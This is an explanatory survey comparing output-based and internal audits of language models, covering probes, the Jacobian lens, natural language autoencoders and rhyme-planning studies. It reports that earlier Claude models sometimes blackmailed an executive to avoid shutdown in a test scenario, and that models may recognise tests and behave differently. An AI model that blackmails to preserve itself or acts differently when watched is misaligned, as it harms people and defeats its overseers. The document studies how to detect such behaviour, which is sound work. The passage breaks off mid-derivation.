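# Reading a language model's intentions from its internal activity, compared with judging it by its outputs

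## What an auditor can see in a model's outputs and in its internal activity

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots, coding agents and email assistants work by repeating this step many times. These systems now read private messages and take actions on people's behalf, so developers and outside researchers audit them for signs that a model would deceive its users or abuse its access. An auditor can examine what the model writes and does, as well as the numbers it computes to produce each word. Someone with the right access can record these numbers and, to some extent, interpret them before the word appears.

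An output-based audit, also called black-box, uses only what the model writes and does, including any reasoning it writes out before its answer. An internal audit, also called white-box or mechanistic, also reads the model's internal numbers or changes them. If a model is about to do something harmful, an auditor might find the plan in those numbers even when the text looks innocent. But an internal measurement can have more than one explanation. If a model is reading a story about blackmail and a measurement shows that the word "blackmail" is active inside it, the model could be planning blackmail or just understanding the story.

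### From text to numbers and back

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of computing stages called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "in" picks up information from "New" and "Orleans". Then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. By the last layer, the last token's vector has to contain everything relevant to predicting the next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program picks a token with a relatively high probability, adds it to the text and runs again.

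The list of numbers at one layer for one token is an activation. It helps to picture a single running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call it the residual stream. In a 2024 model, Claude 3 Sonnet, it had somewhere over 10,000 numbers per token, according to the philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. At the first layer it encodes little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, leaving aside a rescaling step, one multiplication turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

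scores = W_U · h_final

The model multiplies W_U, a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token, by h_final, the residual stream after the last layer. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

An auditor would look at the layers in between, because they hold intermediate results that may never reach the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about an old painting. A reading taken partway through the word "crookedly" gave "nine" at some layers, "seven" at later layers, and the next piece of "crookedly" at the last few. The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

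Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. So if "blackmail" is active at the third line of an email in the prompt, the reply cannot have caused that activity. A written explanation has no such guarantee, since a model can produce one after the fact.

### What an output-based audit does

The auditor starts by building a scenario. In the blackmail case, the auditor might give the model an office email account containing one message that exposes an executive's affair and another in which the same executive arranges to shut the model down, and then let the model act. Because the choice of tokens is partly random, one run shows little, so the auditor repeats the scenario many times and counts how often the model makes threats. People or other models read and grade the transcripts, which include the model's messages, its commands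 to other software, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. The auditor can then change one detail, for example by removing the shutdown message, and see whether the threats stop. Finally, the auditor can ask the model why it acted as it did or whether it took the situation for a test.

An auditor can learn quite a lot from a model's outputs alone. For example, changing one thing in the prompt can expose a cause of the model's behavior that the model never mentions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this kind of query access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the auditor examines the actual system and can easily query it repeatedly. The same paper calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behavior in practice. That now looks too strong, because recent models can recognize a test and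 may behave differently when they do, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, observe that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors try the ones they think of and can miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

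An auditor can read the model's chain of thought, which is written in ordinary sentences and often mentions goals. Chalmers cautions that this written reasoning often misstates what drove the answer and probably leaves a good deal out. The auditor can also ask follow-up questions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the model answers them with access to the whole conversation and may draw an inference that it had not drawn while it was acting. The auditor also has to trust the answer, which is a problem when the audit is testing the model's honesty.

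Two models could both decline to blackmail the executive, one because it would decline in any situation and the other because the setup looks like a test. Their transcripts could match word for word, and an auditor could not tell them apart by running the same scenario another thousand times. A sufficiently convincing scenario might reveal the difference, but the auditor cannot be sure of having built one.

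*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave an early statement of the gap between what a model's outputs show and what it represents internally. It describes the SmartVault, an imagined AI system that guards a diamond by operating a building full of machinery. The system's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the forecasts, and the system carries out the actions whose forecasts look good to them. Some actions tamper with the camera so that it shows the diamond even when the diamond is gone. The predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, or it could not forecast the picture. The obvious approach is therefore to train an additional component, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

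People can supply correct answers only for cases simple enough to follow, and two different kinds of reporter could give those answers. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into an answer. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers on every training example, so training doesn't favor the direct translator, which is the honest one. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. If the people labeling the examples make any mistakes, training favors the human simulator because it reproduces them.

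*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* later tested a small version of the problem on real models, training them to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. Simple classifiers reading the activations, especially in the middle layers, could usually still recover the correct answer. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the correct answers and could check the classifiers against them. The SmartVault question is also about a physical object, a diamond, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately limited themselves to facts of that sort and avoided asking what the AI is "trying" to do. An auditor who wants to read intentions has no comparable object to inspect.

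### Before which word?

The phrase "before it speaks" covers at least three situations, and the case for internal readings differs between them.

An auditor may get a reading from a model's internal activity while the model is still processing its input, before it writes the first word of its reply. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail" appeared in readings taken while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was processing emails about an affair. If the model then starts its written reasoning by stating that the affair gives it leverage, the internal reading only gave the auditor the same information slightly earlier.

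A reading of the model's internal activity may also come before the word that carries out the act. An agent can write several paragraphs of reasoning before it sends a threatening email, and a reading from the middle of those paragraphs precedes the threat. But the paragraphs also precede the threat, so the fair comparison is with a person or program that reads the reasoning as the model produces it.

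In the remaining situation, the content is unverbalized, meaning that the activations represent it but neither the answer nor the chain of thought states it. Internal audits are most useful here, but their readings are also hardest to check because no later sentence will confirm them.

### Instruments and access

Researchers in this area repeatedly use four kinds of tools. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier. Researchers train it on labeled activations, for instance from passages with and without blackmail, and it can detect only the property that the labels mark.

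A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One that Chalmers discusses had 34 million features, with around 100 active at a time. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature stands for.

A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the single words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many contexts.

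A verbalizer is a language model that describes an activation in sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a verbalizer with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description. Sentences can express far more than a word list, but they can also contain confabulations, which are claims that neither the text nor the activation supports.

These tools only read. To find out whether a reading matters, researchers change the activation and watch what happens to the output. Steering adds a direction v to an activation h, and ablation removes one. In symbols, with v scaled to length 1:

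steering: h → h + αv

ablation: h → h − (h · v)v

In one check from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens gave "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

In a second experiment, the researchers added the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading a question about whether it could detect an implanted thought. The model did not name lightning until the point in its reply where the answer belonged. This is partial evidence that the intervention does more than force a word into the output.

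A blank reading, however, is only weak evidence that a model is not planning harm. The same researchers do not claim that all harmful planning passes through the representations their lens can list, and they suspect that a sufficiently practiced behavior might bypass those representations.

What an auditor can do with any of this depends on access. Casper and colleagues distinguished four kinds, which look like this in the blackmail example:

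| Access | What it lets the auditor do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Run the scenario and read what the model writes and does |
| Grey-box | See some internal information as well, such as the probability of each next token |
| White-box | Record activations, steer, ablate, or train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Search training data and documentation for the source of the behavior |

They also described an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy it. When they wrote in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had only black-box access and some documentation, as far as the public knew. The newer methods require much more access. Building a J-lens requires computing how small changes in an activation spread through the rest of the network, and an NLA starts as two copies of the model under study. For a closed model, mostly only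 the developer can use these methods. Outsiders can use them on models whose weights are public, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained NLAs for several of those.

### Four claims an auditor might be making

When an auditor reports that "blackmail" is active inside a model, the report could amount to any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model encodes the information.
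2. The model uses it.
3. The information concerns the model's own future action.
4. The model has adopted that action, and has not merely considered it.

An auditor can talk about a model's goals without settling whether there is a mind behind them. Chalmers suggests speaking of goals in the thin sense in which a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees, and this is enough for an auditor, who wants to know what the system will do. Some people would object that a program that predicts the next word cannot intend anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer a similar objection about belief. They argue that we can't infer how a system achieves what training optimized from the fact that training optimized it, just as we can't infer that humans never track the truth from the fact that evolution selects for reproduction.

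**Encoded.** The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this claim precise. Let Z be the property of interest, here whether the text involves blackmail, and h the activation. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | h) is what remains of it once one has seen the activation. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot fall below H(Z | h). So a probe that does well on new examples shows that the information is there.

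We would expect a model reading about blackmail to hold information about blackmail, since it helps to predict the next word of the story. A probe for blackmail may also have found something else, because a state that correlates with blackmail will correlate with secrets and threats too. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that correlation alone does not settle which of these the state represents. Herrmann and Levinstein found a similar problem with probes for truth. The probes had not picked up truth in general, since their accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not" in them.

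A model can encode information without using it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested whether models respond to the purpose of a message's sender or only to the message's literal content. All six models represented the sender's purpose, but three did not act on it in their default responses.

To test whether a model uses information about Z, Harding proposes removing that information from an activation, leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, and seeing whether the model does worse at its task. Removing the information is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers decode it. The removal therefore has to defeat every plausible probe for Z, not just the auditor's own. Leaving the rest unchanged is also difficult because the same numbers carry other information, so an ablation aimed at "blackmail" may also remove some of the information about "email". Harding also requires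 that the activation could in principle misrepresent Z, because she wants representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops that condition on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

Suppose the ablation works, and the model can no longer summarize the story properly. Then it was using "blackmail", but for the summary.

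**About its own future action.** The reading starts to look like an internal plan only with this claim, because an internal plan is a representation of the model's own later output or action that helps to cause it. A list of active words isn't enough to support the claim. Chalmers notes that a system with the concepts "kill" and "humans" active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". "Blackmail" could be part of the thought that a character in the story is committing it, that the executive is vulnerable to it, that the model will do it, or that the model must not. The J-lens has this weakness because it returns words without the relations between them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also cites earlier research showing that the same internal directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the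 assistant. If blackmail works the same way, an auditor can't tell from the direction alone who is committing it.

A more selective intervention would help. If ablating the "blackmail" representation at some point stops the model from writing a threat, but the model can still accurately describe the story's events, then the representation contributed specifically to the action.

A model may represent an option without adopting it, just as people consider things they never do. It may represent the option in order to reject it, or even because it was told not to choose it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while *not* thinking about them. The representation of "aquariums" was much weaker in the second case but still slightly above zero. A system prompt that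 forbids blackmail could plausibly produce a similarly weak representation of blackmail.

Chalmers would want a reading of a model's internal activity to name the attitude as well as the content, because an intention, a belief and a supposition about the same thing lead to very different behavior. His ideal "thought log" might list a goal of winning a chess game, then a judgment, held with 80 percent confidence, that a certain move will win. He thought no existing method came close to producing such a log broadly and reliably. Verbalizers have since produced sentences in roughly this format, but they include invented details.

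Standards for identifying beliefs in a model are more developed than those for identifying intentions. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like representation to be mostly accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Coherence, uniformity and use seem to apply easily to intentions. Accuracy doesn't, because an intention is neither true nor false. The nearest substitute is whether the model acts on the intention, but this is an imperfect test because a model can change course for good reasons.

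*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention as "choice with commitment" and describes some roles of intentions that go back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent with an intention has to find a means of achieving it, is limited in which further intentions it can take on, and keeps track of whether it is succeeding. After finding "blackmail", an auditor might therefore look for later activations about how to word the threat, and check whether the model stops considering options such as reporting the affair openly. The auditor could also make the first email bounce and see whether the model tries another address.

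## The rhyming couplet planned before it is written

A rhyme is a good place to look for an internal plan. The last word of a couplet has to rhyme with the first line and make sense in the second, so it helps to choose that word early and write toward it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with "A rhyming couplet:" followed by "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

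The model could have improvised this line, writing something sensible about hunger and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could have planned to end on "rabbit" before it wrote "His". The couplet reads the same either way, and the model wrote no chain of thought that might show which happened. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

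To trace where the word came from, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It imitated the small neural networks inside the model's layers using 30 million features, most of which were inactive at any given moment. Replacing those networks with the transcoder let the researchers start from an output word and follow its causes backward, feature by feature. The resulting map, called an attribution graph, describes the replacement, so it only supplies hypotheses about the real model.

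The researchers worked back from "rabbit" and found an important group of features on the newline token, the line break after "grab it". The model had not yet written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later helped produce the word itself.

The researchers then intervened on Haiku directly. Suppressing the planned words at the newline, or injecting other words, strongly changed the probabilities for the end of the line. They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", found in another poem, at one token after another, but this had an effect only at the newline. This is a useful control, because a change that merely made the model more likely to write "green" should have worked at other positions too.

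The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different lead-up that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. For example, the model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One line with "rabbit" injected ended in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

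This meets the definition of an internal plan. It is less clear whether the model had already adopted the plan at the newline, because "habit" was also active there and the model never wrote it. An auditor reading the activity at the newline would have found something more like a list of candidate words than a choice of one.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. They also estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. So the rabbit example shows that a model can plan a rhyme, but we can't infer much from it about how often models do.

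### How a natural language autoencoder works

Researchers have to label a transcoder's features by looking at the texts that activate them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences, without this labeling step. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to repeat the rabbit experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model.

An NLA has two parts. The activation verbalizer (AV) is a copy of the model under study. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector and include a placeholder token in the prompt. They multiply the activation they want to read by a constant and insert it in place of the placeholder's own vector. The AV then writes a few short passages of text.

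The activation reconstructor (AR) is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the AV's description and nothing else. A learned linear map with an offset then turns its last activation into a guess at the original. Training tries to make this guess as close as possible, by minimizing the loss

L = E‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and E is the average over many activations and over the descriptions that the AV might write for each. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

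FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

The vector h̄ is the average activation. An AR that always guessed h̄ would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the average squared distance between the activations and h̄ were 0.5, and the AR's average squared error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

The AR learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The AV chooses words at random from a distribution, so the error can't flow back through its text in the same way, and it learns by reinforcement learning instead. It describes an activation, the AR tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training makes descriptions that lead to small errors more likely.

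The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the AV and AR could in principle settle on a private code. More immediately, an untrained AV writes nonsense when given an activation from the middle of the network, because it has never received one as input. The researchers therefore begin with a warm-start. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what comes before the cut. The AV learns to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the AR learns to produce the activation from the summary.

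The warm-start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs in the study, with Opus 4.6 scoring lower than the two Haiku models. In early experiments without a warm-start, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. To check whether the finished NLAs used a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

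But the warm-start introduces a bias. The instructions to Opus 4.5 asked for the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness". The AV therefore learns from the start to write about upcoming text. If an activation encoded only a comic couplet, a carrot and the sound of "grab it", the AV might still infer "rabbit", because it is a capable language model. The researchers acknowledge that an AV could make inferences that go beyond the activation. The loss discourages this, since an unwarranted "rabbit" should make the reconstruction worse, but it doesn't guarantee that any single word reflects what the activation encodes.

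NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Reading one activation then means generating about 500 tokens of text, so reading every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, which is short for a coding agent's session. A linear probe needs only one multiplication and a sum per activation.

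### From rabbit to mouse

At the newline after "grab it", the AV described playful verse about an animal and gave possible endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". It also cited text that wasn't in the prompt, including a line about a white jacket. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents this reading as showing that Opus 4.6 plans its rhyme in advance. But the AV might infer such an ending on its own, so the reading can't show planning without an intervention.

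Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the AR and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

Much of what the two descriptions share should cancel out here, including the white jacket. They then added this difference to the model's activation at the newline:

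h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Dividing Δ by its length leaves only its direction. Multiplying by ‖h‖ then gives it the same length as the original activation, and α scales the result. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

At that strength and above, the couplets no longer ended in "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers reported an overall success rate of roughly half. Even at the stronger settings, fewer than 80 percent of completions ended in either word, and some were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

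"Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", just as "green" doesn't rhyme with "light" in the earlier experiment. In both cases the intervention was strong enough to override the rhyme. This shows that intervening at the newline can control the ending, but it is weaker evidence about what the model does without intervention. Suppressing "rabbit" in Haiku gives better evidence about that, because the model fell back on "habit", another word that fit.

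The researchers also note that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". They respond with a different experiment, in which a user asks for an odd number but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not introduce any odd number. This suggests that an edit can do more than make the model likely to write the words it adds. But the model's behavior in this setup depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment appears not to replicate on the public version of the model.

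They also tried direct patching, which replaces the activation instead of adding to it:

h → ‖h‖ · AR(edited description)/‖AR(edited description)‖

On Opus 4.6 this changed nothing. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning, it consistently produced "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the AR may reconstruct it badly. Whichever is right, Opus 4.6 does not seem to depend on that one activation for its rhyme. The Haiku result is clearer, but it relied on earlier work with another method to identify the right layer. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar plan in a new model would not know which layer to use.

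### Where other models keep the rhyme

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also looked for planned rhymes, in 23 models with public weights and between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They grouped words into ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". For each pair of families, they computed the difference between the average activations at the end of the first line, multiplied it by 1.5, and added the result to the activations at a single token. For example, without steering, Gemma 2 9B continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme under steering about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without it.

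Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it. They took a second line that the model had written, removed its last word, hid the first line, and asked the model to finish what remained. Every model still produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the line must point toward it. The basic version of this test needs no access to activations, so an output-based audit could have found that models write toward their rhymes, but not where the model represents the rhyme or at which token.

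Maar and colleagues conclude from these results that implicit planning is a universal mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) are more cautious in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They say a model is planning only if the same representation causes the model to write a particular later word, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that makes room for that word, which they call backward planning.

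Hanna and Ameisen's simplest example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80 percent of the time. That model had features for "accountant" active before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying their activity by five corrected many of the failures. The models do plan in this case, but only a word or so ahead.

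They found much less planning in couplets. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about 40 percent of the time in the larger models. Without steering, these models rhymed correctly in about 60 percent of couplets. But the steered lines did not lead to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did. The models usually began the second line with little planning. Near its end, features for the approaching line break made them attend to the first line and copy its sound. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected in Haiku. The models did sometimes plan ahead, mostly for short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

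The disagreement probably comes partly from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model while they checked whether the new wording helped. The model could already get the rhyme from the first line, so the wording could add little. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, which makes a weaker effect detectable.

Maar and colleagues' steering worked in all their models at the last word of the first line, but it had a pronounced effect at the newline only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Changing the activation at the last word may only change which word the model represents as the end of the first line. A model that improvised its rhyme at the last moment would respond to that change in the same way as one that planned it.

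Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities. They first trained linear probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activation at the newline. The probes worked well in the largest models of three families, and anyone who stopped there might have reported a plan in each of them. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the newline, or at the last word, with the activation from a run in which the first line ended differently, for example in "fear" instead of "fright". If the model relies on that position, its second line should rhyme with "fear". With all layers replaced at once, the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme was as follows:

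| Model | Replacing the last word | Replacing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Among the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline to any real extent. Around its thirtieth layer, the information that controls the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline. They traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, which are separate units of the attention mechanism. In the other models, the newline may pick up the sound of the rhyme word without any later step using it. A probe at the newline would then predict the coming rhyme correctly from information the model does not use.

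The replacement experiments used only five pairs of prompts, but steering with much more data gave the same result for the largest model in each family. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model that plans.

Another attempt to find planned rhymes in an open model failed. The J-lens's developers had changed whether a poem ended with "the coming fight" or "the morning light" by swapping one word's direction for another's. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, reports that he and two colleagues reproduced the main J-lens findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, but not the poetry result. He thinks this could well be due to an error on their part or to a weaker model, but gives no further details. The failure concerns the J-lens test, so it doesn't count directly against the feature or NLA experiments. It does fit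 the other studies' finding that earlier Qwen models seem to fetch the rhyme from the first line when it is needed.

### A plan or a useful by-product

A model's activations can hold information about later words even if the model isn't planning. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) credits Wu and colleagues (2024) with distinguishing two explanations for this. In "pre-caching", the model does some work at the present token only because it will be useful for later tokens. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes whatever helps with the present token, and the same features turn out to be useful later.

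Activations can easily seem to show planning when they only contain information that happens to be useful later. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but counting by twos doesn't take a plan. In a related example from Nanda, a model that reads the name Michael Jordan retrieves the facts it has stored about him, including that he played basketball, before it reaches any question about sport. If such a question follows, the answer is already in the activations, even though the model didn't anticipate the question.

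"Rabbit" might be a breadcrumb of this kind. Representing a hungry animal could help the model produce "His hunger", and would also account for "starving". But this does not easily explain "habit", which was active at the same place and resembles "rabbit" only in sound, or why injected words so often landed at the very end of the line. Both facts suggest that the features had something to do with the final position. But Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how much the "rabbit" features helped with the word "His", so the features could have developed both to help with the next words and to prepare the end of the line.

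An auditor can use a breadcrumb, since it may still give advance notice of what a model will write. But breadcrumbs exist only where the same information helps the model choose both the present word and the later one. When a model is drafting the polite opening of an email, information about the threat at the end may not be useful yet.

### How far ahead the activations reach

Several studies have looked for information about longer stretches of future text. In work on "emergent response planning", Dong and colleagues (2025) asked models to write stories and probed their activations on the prompt for properties of the upcoming story. Hanna and Ameisen say the study treats successful probing as evidence of planning, an inference they reject for the same reason as in the counting example. A request for a story also narrows down what the story will be like, so probing should succeed to some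 extent even if the model has only understood the request.

Pochinkov and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by defining planning only as the presence of readable information about text the model has yet to write. They took activations from Llama 3.2 3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to recover the next paragraph. One method inserted the activations into an almost empty prompt and let the model continue. The other used a linear map to turn the activations into a summary vector, which a separate decoder expanded into text.

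The two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph. A continuation written without any context scored 0.20, and one written with the full context scored 0.82. When the model was given the first five tokens of the real paragraph, its continuation scored 0.50, so the activations were roughly as informative as those five tokens. The second method recovered at least a related subject 76 percent of the time, but moderately detailed content only 3 percent of the time. When the researchers tried to read an outline of the whole response at the end of the prompt, only 24 percent of the results matched even minimal details.

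They also had Gemma 2 9B write about two topics in successive paragraphs. Before the paragraph break, its activations showed almost no sign of the second topic. The similarity score was 0.12 before the break and 0.48 at the break. Ma and Rui found a similarly short range in ordinary prose, where their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

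How far ahead a model plans seems to depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and on finding routes through a network of numbered points. They compressed the model's activations on the prompt into a single code, did the same for its state at each later token, and measured the mutual information between the prompt's code and each later one. Harding's definition of encoding also uses mutual information.

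In the grammar task, it fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token after the first, while in the route task it stayed comparatively high. On short routes, the prompt code even carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers compare this to a person solving a maze by working back from the exit. A model needs some view of the rest of the route to choose its first step correctly, but it can mostly produce a grammatical sentence by looking only a few words ahead.

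Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also gave each network two correct routes and a decoy. When the model wrote one correct route, the prompt code still carried information about the other. In models trained in the usual way, it carried 7.6 times as much about the unused correct route as about the decoy on short routes, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. The unused route is like "habit" in the couplet, an option that the model represented but did not take. These results are statistical associations, since the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the models used this information. Their method also describes averages over many prompts rather than single prompts.

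There are reasons to expect stronger planning in other models. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with model size, although even at 14 billion parameters models rarely planned several tokens ahead. They also note that in ordinary training the model always sees the correct earlier words. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an", so failing to plan does little harm. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, which should put more pressure on it to plan. None of these studies tested that prediction directly, but Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in models after instruction training.

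For an auditor, the couplet is an unusually easy case. The researchers knew that a rhyme was coming, knew roughly where to look, and could check their reading one line later. The model also had no reason to hide the word. Lindsey and colleagues' experiments make a strong case that Haiku represented a single word throughout a line and wrote toward it. A blackmail scheme might involve many steps and need not end in a particular word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers could trace such cases back from a broader action, such as a refusal or a recommendation, once they have found a direction in the activations that corresponds to it, but they note that few researchers have tried this so far.

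## What the blackmail test shows before the first word of the reply

A model can blackmail someone without using the word "blackmail", for example by writing only that it would be a shame if the board found out. Another model might use the word several times while explaining why it won't do it. So an auditor who reads a model's activations before the reply can't simply look for one word, as they could when checking whether the model has planned a particular rhyme.

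In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a blackmail scenario from earlier Anthropic research. The model has access to an office email account and finds messages about an executive's affair and about the executive's plan to shut the model down by the end of the day. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, Sonnet 4.5 never does. The researchers used the J-lens to read the model's activations at selected points in the emails, before it had written anything.

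### How the Jacobian lens turns an activation into words

The J-lens assigns each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in the residual stream, the one that generally makes the model more likely to say that word. To see where these directions come from, take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token position t, and add a tiny vector δ to it. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions. It therefore shifts the residual stream after the last layer, both at position t and at the positions that follow. If δ is small enough, the shift at a position t′ is close to linear:

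Δh_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The term in brackets is the Jacobian, a square table of numbers. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number at the end changes with the j-th number at layer ℓ.

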